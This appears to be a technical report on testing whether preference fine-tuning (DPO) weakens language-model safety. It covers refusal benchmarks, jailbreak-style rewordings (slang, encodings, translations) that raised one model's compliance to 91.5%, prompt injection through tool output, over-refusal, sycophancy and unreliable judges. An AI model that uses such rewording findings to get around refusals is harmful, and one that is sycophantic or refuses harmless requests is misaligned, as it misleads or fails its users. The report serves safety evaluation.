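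Simple rewording can be enough to make a model comply with a harmful request. SORRY-Bench includes 20 variations of each request, such as slang, misspellings, persuasion, encodings and translations, which add 8,800 prompts. Latif and colleagues ran them on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the most effective style. Because 91.5% is the highest rate among 20 styles, it does not estimate how often ordinary users would get harmful help. A test of DPO should compare the compliance rate for each style before and after training.

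StrongREJECT also measures how much help the model gave. A judge rates whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is, and these ratings are combined into a score from 0 to 1. A vague answer therefore scores lower than precise instructions. But the score can also rise because the model has become better at answering, even if it refuses just as often, so a team should report the refusal rate alongside the score.

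StrongREJECT also has more than one version. *Safety for Whom?* used 313 prompts, while Ettinger and colleagues drew 2,294 from a larger version with 37 types of adversarial wording. Only the larger version tests whether a model resists such wording.

*RSI Arena* (2026) used StrongREJECT to test models after post-training that ignored safety. AI agents trained ten models on a task whose instructions did not mention safety. On StrongREJECT's 100-point scale, where higher scores mean more harmful help, the three worst models scored between 31.4 and 43.6, compared with 16.9 for the base model they started from. Those three refused 54% to 64% of the harmful requests, while Nvidia's own Instruct version refused 99%. The agents chose their own training methods, so this is evidence about neglecting safety in general and not about DPO.

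Test results on encoded requests need careful interpretation, as Latif and colleagues point out. A model that cannot decode a request will not give harmful help, and the test may record this as safe behaviour. If DPO makes the model better at decoding requests, its rate of unsafe responses can rise even though its willingness to help has not changed.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

To interpret a change in refusals, a team also needs to test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If the model refuses both kinds less often, DPO has probably lowered its general tendency to refuse. If it refuses fewer harmful requests but just as many harmless ones, it has become worse at telling them apart, which is the more serious problem.

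XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, including homonyms, figures of speech and questions about historical events. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts. Lambert and colleagues and Ettinger and colleagues both report one accuracy figure for the whole set, which can stay the same if the model becomes more compliant with both kinds of prompt. *Spectral Unforgetting* reports over-refusal on the safe prompts alone, which is easier to interpret.

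XSTest may also be too easy. K2-V2 scored 87.9 on it, so it must have answered at least 78% of the safe prompts, but it answered only 5.7% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. A model can answer a question about killing a computer process and still refuse almost any prompt phrased like an attack.

OR-Bench, a much larger set of harmless-looking requests, revealed over-refusal in Llama that Neuwinger and colleagues' own lookalike prompts did not. But some of OR-Bench's prompts may be harmful, so a lower refusal rate isn't always better.

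A model can have a low risk score but refuse many harmless requests. On FORTRESS, another safety benchmark, the model with the lowest risk in *RSI Arena* refused 22.8% of benign prompts, compared with 2.4% for Nvidia's Instruct model. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B had an unsafe rate of 0.4% on translated requests but refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts.

### Sycophancy, truthfulness, bias and privacy

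DPO can change behaviours that have little to do with refusing. The clearest example is sycophantic agreement, which more than doubled during Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO stage. Blank and colleagues' test, in which the user objects to a correct answer, is easy to reproduce at a small scale with questions that both checkpoints answer correctly. The test works better with several objections than with one, and these should include some that name no alternative answer, because those revealed the change in Olmo 3.

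TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Lambert and colleagues used its multiple-choice version, which tests whether a model recognises a true statement but not whether it will make a false one when a user wants to hear it. MASK, which *RSI Arena* used to measure honesty, comes closer to testing this because it checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. MASK is worth adding when the preference pairs reward agreement or persuasion.

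BBQ tests for stereotyping with multiple-choice questions about people's age, race, religion and other characteristics. Some questions don't give enough information to decide, so the correct answer is that it can't be known. Evaluations should report BBQ's accuracy and bias scores separately, because both can rise together. During DPO, the 32B Olmo 3 Instruct model's accuracy rose from 85.5 to 86.1, but its bias score on the questions with too little information also rose, from 8.6 to 11.0, which means more of its answers relied on a stereotype.

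Privacy covers two behaviours. The first is refusing to help somebody obtain or misuse another person's data, which ordinary sets of harmful requests already test. *ForesightSafety Bench* has a separate category for it. This was Qwen3-max's weakest category, and its violations rose from 2% on plain requests to 18% under attack. The second behaviour is keeping a secret that a user has told the model, as in Li and colleagues' leakage test. A model that handles customer records needs the second test even if it passes the first.

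### Longer conversations and other languages

Most preference data, including Olmo 3 Instruct's, consist of single exchanges, so DPO does little to directly train how the model behaves later in a conversation. A user can also spread a harmful request over several messages, none of which looks alarming alone. CoSafe (Yu et al., 2024) tests models on harmful questions whose meaning depends on earlier turns. Its conversations follow a fixed script, so it does not test what a persistent user would try next.

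An easier check is to put each plain harmful request after a harmless exchange on the same topic. This tests whether the model still refuses after an established pattern of helpful answers, but not whether it can recognise a harmful aim that emerges gradually.

Testing in several languages matters for a similar reason. Neuwinger and colleagues put 200 HarmBench requests to Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct in English and got no unsafe answers, but the average unsafe rate was 13.7% when they translated the requests into other languages. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, giving unsafe answers to 13.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translated ones. An English score therefore can't be used as an upper or lower bound on the risk in other languages.

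The MSafeTemp benchmark covers 60 languages. It includes harmless counterparts to its harmful prompts, with almost the same wording, and versions with local organisations, events and slurs. Because its prompts come from automatic translation and adaptation, a native speaker should check a sample in each language the developer intends to support. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) covers four languages and gives separate scores for detailed policy categories.

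### Visible reasoning and missing answers

Some open models write out their reasoning before the answer, and users can read it. The reasoning may contain instructions that the model refuses to give in its final answer. Ettinger and colleagues removed the reasoning before scoring, so their safety results for the Think models cover only the final answers.

Latif and colleagues judged the thinking and the final answer separately. They report an unsafe rate for final answers and a combined rate, which counts a response as unsafe if either part gives real help. When they switched on thinking in four sizes of Qwen3, the unsafe rate for final answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 points, and the combined rate rose by 5.2 to 13.4 points. Testing only the final answers would have missed part of the increase.

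Reasoning models can also run out of tokens before they reach an answer. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%, though nothing suggests that the model was refusing. Since DPO can change the length of a model's responses, a team should report the share of missing answers for both checkpoints.

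### Unsafe actions on legitimate requests

A model that can send messages, edit files or change records can do harm while carrying out an acceptable request. Refusal tests don't measure this kind of harm, but ToolEmu, the benchmark in Plaut's experiment, does. Its main weakness is that language models simulate the tools and score the results, so errors in either step affect the score.

Other agent benchmarks do not replace a test of whether a model acts carelessly on an ordinary request. AgentHarm gives openly harmful tasks to a model that has tools. InjecAgent checks whether a model follows instructions that an attacker has planted in its tools' output, and R-Judge tests whether a model recognises risks in records of an agent's actions.

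More capable models may do better on agent safety tests simply because they understand the task. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) therefore reran R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and one other agent benchmark on up to 22 models, alongside tests of general knowledge and difficult science questions. After DPO, an agent may make fewer dangerous changes because it fails more tasks, not because it is more careful. A team can check for this by recording how many tasks each checkpoint completes.

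### Which benchmarks still separate models in 2026?

Benchmarks become less useful when they saturate, meaning that most models get nearly the same score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated. It also notes that saturation depends on the models being compared, so a test that no longer separates frontier models can still be useful for a small open model.

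| Benchmark | Recent results | Use after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, English | Four of eight open models at 0.5% unsafe or lower in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests | A quick check, never the only one |
| WildGuardTest | Olmo 3 Instruct checkpoints between 97.8 and 99.8 | Little use for models that already score this high |
| ToxiGen | Every Olmo 3 checkpoint at 99.9 or 100 | Can be left out |
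| AIR-BENCH 2024 | AIR-BENCH Live updates its prompts | Use the newer version |
| SORRY-Bench and AILuminate | Unsafe rates of 2.5–5.5% for commercial models and up to 58.2% for small open ones in Latif and colleagues' audit | Still useful, especially by category |
| StrongREJECT | Refusals between 54% and 99% in *RSI Arena* | Still useful |

Top models can saturate even a new benchmark. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score the maximum of 1.00, as they do on the 2024 prompts, while the other 12 models score between 0.17 and 0.89. DeepSeek V3.2 scores 0.20 lower on the new prompts than on the 2024 ones. The benchmark gives a full point for every refusal, so a high score does not show whether a model over-refuses.

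The most sensitive tests are those on which the SFT checkpoint refuses most requests but not nearly all of them. A high starting score is less of a problem for comparing a model before and after DPO than for ranking models, because the score can still fall. But the requests that a model refuses most firmly are likely to be the last to change. A very low starting score is useless because the model has few refusals to lose. For example, the 32B Olmo 3 Think model refused 17.6% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts after SFT and 17.5% after DPO.

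### A minimum suite and a fuller one

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, so any team has to leave most of them out. Published advice covers only part of how to choose. Xie and colleagues recommend narrow categories, so that developers can select those that fit their own policy. Latif and colleagues recommend checking visible reasoning, counting missing answers separately from refusals and testing reworded requests. They also consider an over-refusal test such as XSTest necessary. Neuwinger and colleagues' results support testing in every language that matters.

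The suite below combines this advice with the evidence on DPO. None of these sources proposes the whole suite, and nobody has tested whether it catches most cases of safety erosion.

| Behaviour | Minimum for a small team | Additions for a public release |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | SORRY-Bench, by domain | AILuminate; more prompts in the most serious categories |
| Adversarial wording | Harmful half of WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT with adversarial wording; SORRY-Bench variations |
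| Harmless lookalikes | Safe half of XSTest; harmless half of WildJailbreak | OR-Bench, after removing prompts that are really harmful |
| Sycophancy | Several objections to 200 correct answers | Repeated objections in longer conversations |
| Truthfulness and bias | Only if the pairs concern them | MASK and BBQ |
| Privacy | Secrets test, if the model handles personal data | Secrets test in every case; requests to misuse personal data |
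| Several turns | Twenty conversations written and read by hand | CoSafe, plus human testers |
| Other languages | SORRY-Bench translated into each supported language | MSafeTemp, with native speakers checking a sample |
| Visible reasoning | Separate scores for reasoning and answer, if users see both | The same, on every test of harmful requests |
| Tool use | ToolEmu, if the model has tools | AgentHarm and InjecAgent; tests with the product's real tools |
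| Topic of the pairs | 100 to 200 prompts written for the purpose | A larger set reviewed by specialists |

The first three rows of the minimum suite contain 2,940 prompts in total. If the training data drew on WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT with adversarial wording is a better choice for the second row. A team that tries many DPO settings should leave one test of harmful requests unused until it has chosen a checkpoint.

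The table is meant to show losses in individual behaviours, which an average could hide, so each row needs its own result. If a team averages several benchmarks, both checkpoints must have scores for all of them. *Safety for Whom?* gives the same warning about its own scripts, which average whichever results are present.

### Tests for the pairs themselves

The last row of the table matters because DPO changes a model most directly on prompts like those in its data. If the model was trained on medical answers, a general set of harmful requests may contain only a handful of medical ones. MedSafetyBench (Han et al., 2024) supplies more, based on principles of medical ethics. The model may also give unsafe answers to questions that aren't harmful requests. If the chosen answers were more direct and confident than the rejected ones, it may have learned to recommend a dose without asking about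 the patient's kidneys, or to reassure somebody whose symptoms need urgent care. The tests should include questions that could expose these failures, with a clinician's description of what a safe answer must contain.

If the preference pairs are about programming, the tests should include requests to write malware and legitimate security requests that use the same vocabulary. If the pairs reward a warm, agreeable style, the tests should include users who hold a false belief or want approval for a harmful decision. Reading a few dozen pairs and asking what else the chosen answers have in common is a good way to find test questions, though Blank and colleagues showed that a reader can miss a signal spread thinly over the whole set.

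If one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, a team can run the tests on both models before training. The difference between their results may predict changes in sycophancy better than changes in refusals, but a large difference on any test is a good reason to repeat that test after DPO.

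## How should the comparison be run so that a loss of safety is seen?

The effect of DPO on safety is the difference in safety between the checkpoint before DPO and the checkpoint after it. A team should test both checkpoints itself, on the same prompts and under the same conditions, rather than rely on a published score for the earlier one.

### Setting up the comparison

1. Before training, write down how large a loss is acceptable and which tests will decide.
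2. Search the training data for the test prompts and remove any matches.
3. Have the SFT checkpoint answer every test prompt, several times each.
4. Do the same with a few checkpoints from during the run and with the final one. Keep the system prompt, chat template, decoding settings, token limit and software unchanged.
5. Give all the answers to one judge, shuffled together and without the names of the checkpoints.
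6. Count the prompts that went from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe, and read their answers.

The chat template is the fixed text that marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports a test in which an early checkpoint answered four questions, using three versions of its training template and three templates from other chat models. With the unfamiliar templates, the average probability the model gave to its own tokens fell from 0.656 to 0.347, and it answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photograph. Nonsense gives little real help with harm, so a template error in the second test could look like a gain in safety.

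Decoding settings control how the model picks each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Latif and colleagues varied the temperature for the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Its unsafe rate on AILuminate stayed between 5.2% and 6.4% up to a temperature of 1.0 but reached 14.1% at 1.3, a bigger rise than they measured during DPO. The settings should match those of the released product. Under greedy decoding, VibeThinker-3B often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, which explains most of its missing answers on AILuminate. With sampling at a temperature of 0.6, it finished 97.1% of its answers on a related set of prompts.

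For the second step, the Manacá developers searched their training data for 13-word sequences that also appeared in any of 15,026 benchmark items. They found 73 matches, none in the safety tests. Such a search misses paraphrases and translations. Test prompts can also leak through repeated use. Latif and colleagues kept their 200 test prompts out of training but had already tested earlier runs on them, so they don't call the set untouched.

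### A worked example

Suppose the SFT checkpoint gives unsafe answers to 14 of 450 harmful prompts (3.1%) and the DPO checkpoint to 27 (6.0%). This table compares the two checkpoints' answers prompt by prompt.

| | Safe after DPO | Unsafe after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safe before DPO | 416 | 20 |
| Unsafe before DPO | 7 | 7 |

The McNemar test uses only the 20 + 7 = 27 prompts whose label changed. If DPO had no effect on safety, a change in either direction would be equally likely. The test statistic is

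z = (20 − 7) / √(20 + 7) = 2.50

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.012. An exact version, which Latif and colleagues use, asks how often 27 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 7. The answer is 1.9% of the time.

An unpaired test ignores which prompts changed and compares 14 failures out of 450 with 27 out of 450. It gives z = 2.08 and p = 0.038, which is weaker evidence than the paired test gives from the same answers. The advantage of pairing depends on how many failures the two checkpoints share. If all 14 original failures had stayed unsafe and 13 new ones had appeared, the paired z would be 3.61. It would be 2.03, no better than the unpaired result, if the checkpoints had no failures in common.

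Pairing can also reveal changes that leave the total the same. In the Manacá tests, two models each refused 17 of 184 harmless prompts, but they did not refuse any of the same ones.

A model that gives unsafe answers 3% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of giving none in 100 prompts. Zero failures in 100 prompts are therefore still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. To lower that limit to 1%, a team needs about 300 prompts with no failures.

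Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm. With 11 independent tests and a 5% threshold for each, a harmless DPO run has a 43% chance of failing at least one. A team can reduce this risk by choosing one or two tests in advance to decide the result and using the rest only to identify what to check further, or by lowering the threshold to account for the number of tests.

### Fixing the acceptable loss

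A small test can miss a large loss of safety, so a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that safety held. A better rule is to set a limit in advance, say a rise of 2 percentage points in the unsafe rate, and pass the checkpoint only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise is below that limit. In the example, the rise is 2.9 points and the interval runs from 0.6 to 5.1, so the checkpoint fails.

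With 450 prompts, the checkpoint would have failed even if equal numbers of prompts had changed label in each direction, because the interval would still have reached 2.3 points. If 6% of prompts change label, as here, a checkpoint that is exactly as safe as before needs about 1,200 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. A team that can't test that many has to accept a looser limit or take more answers per prompt.

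The limit should cover over-refusal too. Zbib and colleagues recommend setting targets for both harmful-prompt refusal and over-refusal before choosing a configuration. When they raised their target for refusing harmful prompts from 90% to 95%, over-refusal rose by 7.8 to 23.4 points in four models, and no tested configuration of the fifth model met the target.

### Why one answer per prompt is not enough

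A model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Suppose 60 of the 450 prompts each get an unsafe answer 20% of the time and the others never do. Two tests of the same checkpoint, with one answer per prompt, would each find about 12 unsafe answers, but about 19 prompts would get a safe answer in one test and an unsafe answer in the other. This noise alone gives the difference between the two unsafe-answer rates a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, which falls to 0.3 with eight answers per prompt.

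Safety results can change between runs even with greedy decoding. Latif and colleagues tested four versions of VibeThinker-3B twice on 200 prompts with greedy decoding and the same recorded settings. One version was 3.0 points less safe than the original in the first test and 5.5 points safer in the second. At most one answer in 100 was identical across the two tests. The likely cause is rounding, which varies with how the software groups prompts and can change one token and then everything after it. Little of the variation came from the judge, which gave the same label every time to 98.7% of the saved answers from one of these tests when it labelled them five times.

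*The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging each prompt by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. It recommends at least three answers per prompt for a benchmark and ten or more before deployment.

Extra answers do not replace extra prompts. Latif and colleagues split the variance of a prompt's average into two parts:

variance = variance of pᵢ across prompts + (1/K) × average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

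Here pᵢ is the chance of an unsafe answer to prompt i, and K is the number of answers. A larger K shrinks only the second part, so a team can't treat eight answers to each of 450 prompts as 3,600 independent results. The bootstrap accounts for this by drawing 450 prompts at random with replacement and keeping all of both checkpoints' answers to each one. It then recalculates the difference and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences is the confidence interval.

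### How judges fail

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 answers. The list was right 77.5% of the time and missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly those worded indirectly. SORRY-Bench's judge model was right 90.0% of the time. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap on answers to XSTest, where phrase matching agreed with humans 90.0% of the time and WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed 96.3% of the time.

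Phrase matching is especially risky after DPO, because training can change how a model words its refusals. If the new checkpoint declines without a stock phrase, the search will wrongly count a lost refusal. The Manacá developers read six answers that their detector had not counted as refusals. Four were refusals in unexpected wording, and only one was a real failure.

Model judges can make the opposite mistake. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), people read 500 responses that a small judge model had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer.

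Using one judge for both checkpoints does not cancel its errors. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that process audio, checked its judge against human labels on 500 answers. The judge labelled 43 of 314 safe answers unsafe and 3 of 186 unsafe answers safe. At those error rates, the true rates of 3.1% and 6.0% in the example would be measured as about 16.3% and 18.8%. The measured rise would shrink slightly, from 2.9 to 2.4 points, but the false alarms would add enough noise to lower the unpaired z from 2.08 to about 1.0.

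Judges also disagree with each other. Latif and colleagues found that, on the same answers, Claude Haiku marked about 23% unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. They report that the three judges ranked checkpoints in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but judges can still disagree about which of two checkpoints is safer. Between Olmo 3's base model and the version trained with RL on general chat, the unsafe rate rose from 50% to 67% according to Haiku, but fell from 33% to 31% according to GPT and from 28% to 21% according to Opus. A test of DPO also compares just two checkpoints, so a second judge is worth using when the result is close.

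The judge's instructions also need to stay fixed. The Manacá report cites a study of HarmBench in which the choice of instructions changed the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 points.

A judge's reliability also depends on the topic. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges label answers about violence and answers giving advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges were more reliable on violence. On regulated advice, one of them called most answers unsafe, while the others did not. Raw agreement can also be misleading. One judge gave the same refusal label to advice and its translations 99.9% of the time, yet its agreement after correcting for chance was zero, because the set had almost no refusals. A team that checks its judge should therefore include plenty of both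 safe and unsafe answers.

A judge that is accurate in one language or script may be less accurate in another. Zbib and colleagues' judge was right on 77.5% of answers in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters), about 11 percentage points below its overall accuracy.

A judge model can also refuse to score an answer. MT-Bench-PT, a Portuguese chat benchmark, has six safety questions, and the Manacá developers found that their judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of them regardless of the answer. The API returned each refusal as a normal response, not an error, so the scoring code left out those two questions and averaged the other four. The same omission affected eight earlier reports from the project.

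In that case the missing scores depended only on the question and affected every model equally. In a DPO comparison they could depend on the answer, and if the judge declined to score the most harmful answers, the worst failures would be missing from the results.

Missing text can cause a similar error. In Latif and colleagues' audit, 17.6% of GPT-5.5's results on AILuminate counted as safe although the judge had no text to read, because the reply was empty or the provider had blocked it. Leaving these out raises the unsafe rate from 2.5% to 3.0%. The team needs to count missing answers, judge refusals and judge errors separately for each checkpoint. It can then calculate the result twice, first treating them all as safe and then as unsafe.

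People should read the answers that decide the result, without knowing which checkpoint produced which. In the worked example, these are the 54 answers to the 27 prompts where the judge's verdict changed, two for each prompt. People should also read the answers to a random sample of the 416 prompts where the judge called both answers safe.

### What training metrics and cheap checks miss

The Manacá attempt with near-perfect training curves used pairs that each contrasted a good refusal with the model's own harmful answer. The average margin reached 1.03, but the trained model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

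The log-probabilities help explain this. The average reward of the chosen refusals, which is β times their gain in log-probability, was 0.85. With β at 0.1, a typical refusal had become e^8.5, or about 4,900, times more likely, but the model still wrote none on the sixteen prompts, though so few prompts can't rule out a true refusal rate of up to 17%. This run was meant to teach refusals, but training metrics are no better at showing whether a run has removed them, which only generated answers can show.

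Generating and judging hundreds of answers at every checkpoint is slow, so a team can track two figures that are quicker to compute between full evaluations. The team computes both on a set of harmful prompts reserved for monitoring.

The first is the log-probability of stored refusals. Before DPO, the team saves the SFT checkpoint's refusals of these prompts. At each later checkpoint, it calculates their average log-probability, which needs one pass through the model per refusal and no judge. The signal is weak. In the toy model, a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 73% lowers the log-probability by only 0.26, and a harmless change in wording could easily lower it by more. The first few tokens are more informative than the whole text because they mostly determine whether the response is a refusal.

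The second is the KL divergence from the reference model on the same prompts. The team can estimate it from stored answers if these are a fair sample of everything the SFT checkpoint writes, including any harmful answers. Latif and colleagues note that, by Pinsker's inequality, the unsafe rate cannot have changed by more than √(KL/2). A very small KL divergence therefore guarantees that the rate has barely changed. However, ruling out a change of 2 percentage points requires a KL divergence below 0.0008 nats, and a value of 1 allows a change of 71 points. A large value also does not show whether the model has become safer or less safe.

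A KL estimate limits the change in a model's behaviour only for the prompts and system prompt used to calculate it. In one of Latif and colleagues' runs, the estimate stayed tiny, but they had calculated it with a safety system prompt that they left out of the final test, so it put no limit on the change they were testing for.

A short generation test, with perhaps 100 adversarial prompts, is worth running several times during training. Refusals may fall slowly at first and faster later, so the tests should be closer together towards the end. Intermediate checkpoints can also offer a better trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. In one of Zbib and colleagues' SFT runs, over-refusal fell from 39.9% to 19.5% between steps 50 and 200, while the model still refused over 92% of harmful prompts. If the team uses these tests to choose a checkpoint, the final comparison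 needs different prompts, because picking the best of several noisy scores usually makes a checkpoint look better than it is.

### What hosted services check

Microsoft's documentation for fine-tuning on Azure describes two checks. The service screens the training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. Before the customer can deploy the trained model, the service also tests it for harmful responses with Azure's built-in safety metrics. The first check can't catch a loss of safety caused by harmless preference pairs, because they contain nothing to flag. The second might, but a model can pass a fixed threshold and still be less safe than it was before tuning.

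OpenAI's *Safety checks* is mainly about screening users' requests to its models, and it refers developers to separate guidance on fine-tuning safety. In an earlier version of the page, OpenAI states it runs safety checks on all its models, including fine-tuned ones.

A hosted check can also give different results over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer says that retraining on a dataset that had passed before, with the same settings and random seed, produced a model that failed. The reply says that OpenAI has released an update to prevent this from recurring.

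OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It has not accepted training jobs from new organisations since May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027, according to the notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Its Evals platform, which developers use to run their own tests, becomes read-only on October 31, 2026 and is due to shut down a month later, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Teams with tests there will need to move them to keep comparing new checkpoints with old ones.

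### Finding the cause of a drop

If the DPO checkpoint fails, the team should first search the preference data for harmful requests and check which answers are marked as preferred. The team can then repeat the run three times, once with safety pairs added, once with a cross-entropy term added, and once with both, and compare the results with the original run.

| Runs that keep refusals in place | Most likely reading |
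|---|---|
| Both runs with safety pairs | The data lacked useful safety pairs |
| Both runs with a cross-entropy term | Refusals already in the data were losing probability |
| Only the run with both | The data needed safety pairs, but DPO alone also made their refusals less likely |
| None of them | Too few safety pairs, too high a learning rate, or another cause |

These readings are inferences from the mathematics of the losses. If the cross-entropy term makes refusals weaker still, that also fits the toy model.

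All the runs should start from the same SFT checkpoint and take the same number of steps, so the new safety pairs should replace randomly chosen harmless ones. The team should also compare how much helpfulness each run gained. Without that comparison, a change that simply weakens training will look like a remedy, because it will preserve refusals too.

One run of each version may not be enough. When Zbib and colleagues repeated their chosen SFT recipes with three random seeds, the refusal rate on harmful prompts had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.1 points. If DPO runs vary by 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, about half the rise in the worked example. With three seeds for each of the four versions, the team can compare the six runs that include a given change with the six that don't, reducing the standard error of the difference to about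 0.6 points. The standard error is twice as large when estimating whether the two changes work better together.

A team that can afford only one extra run should add safety pairs if its data have none.
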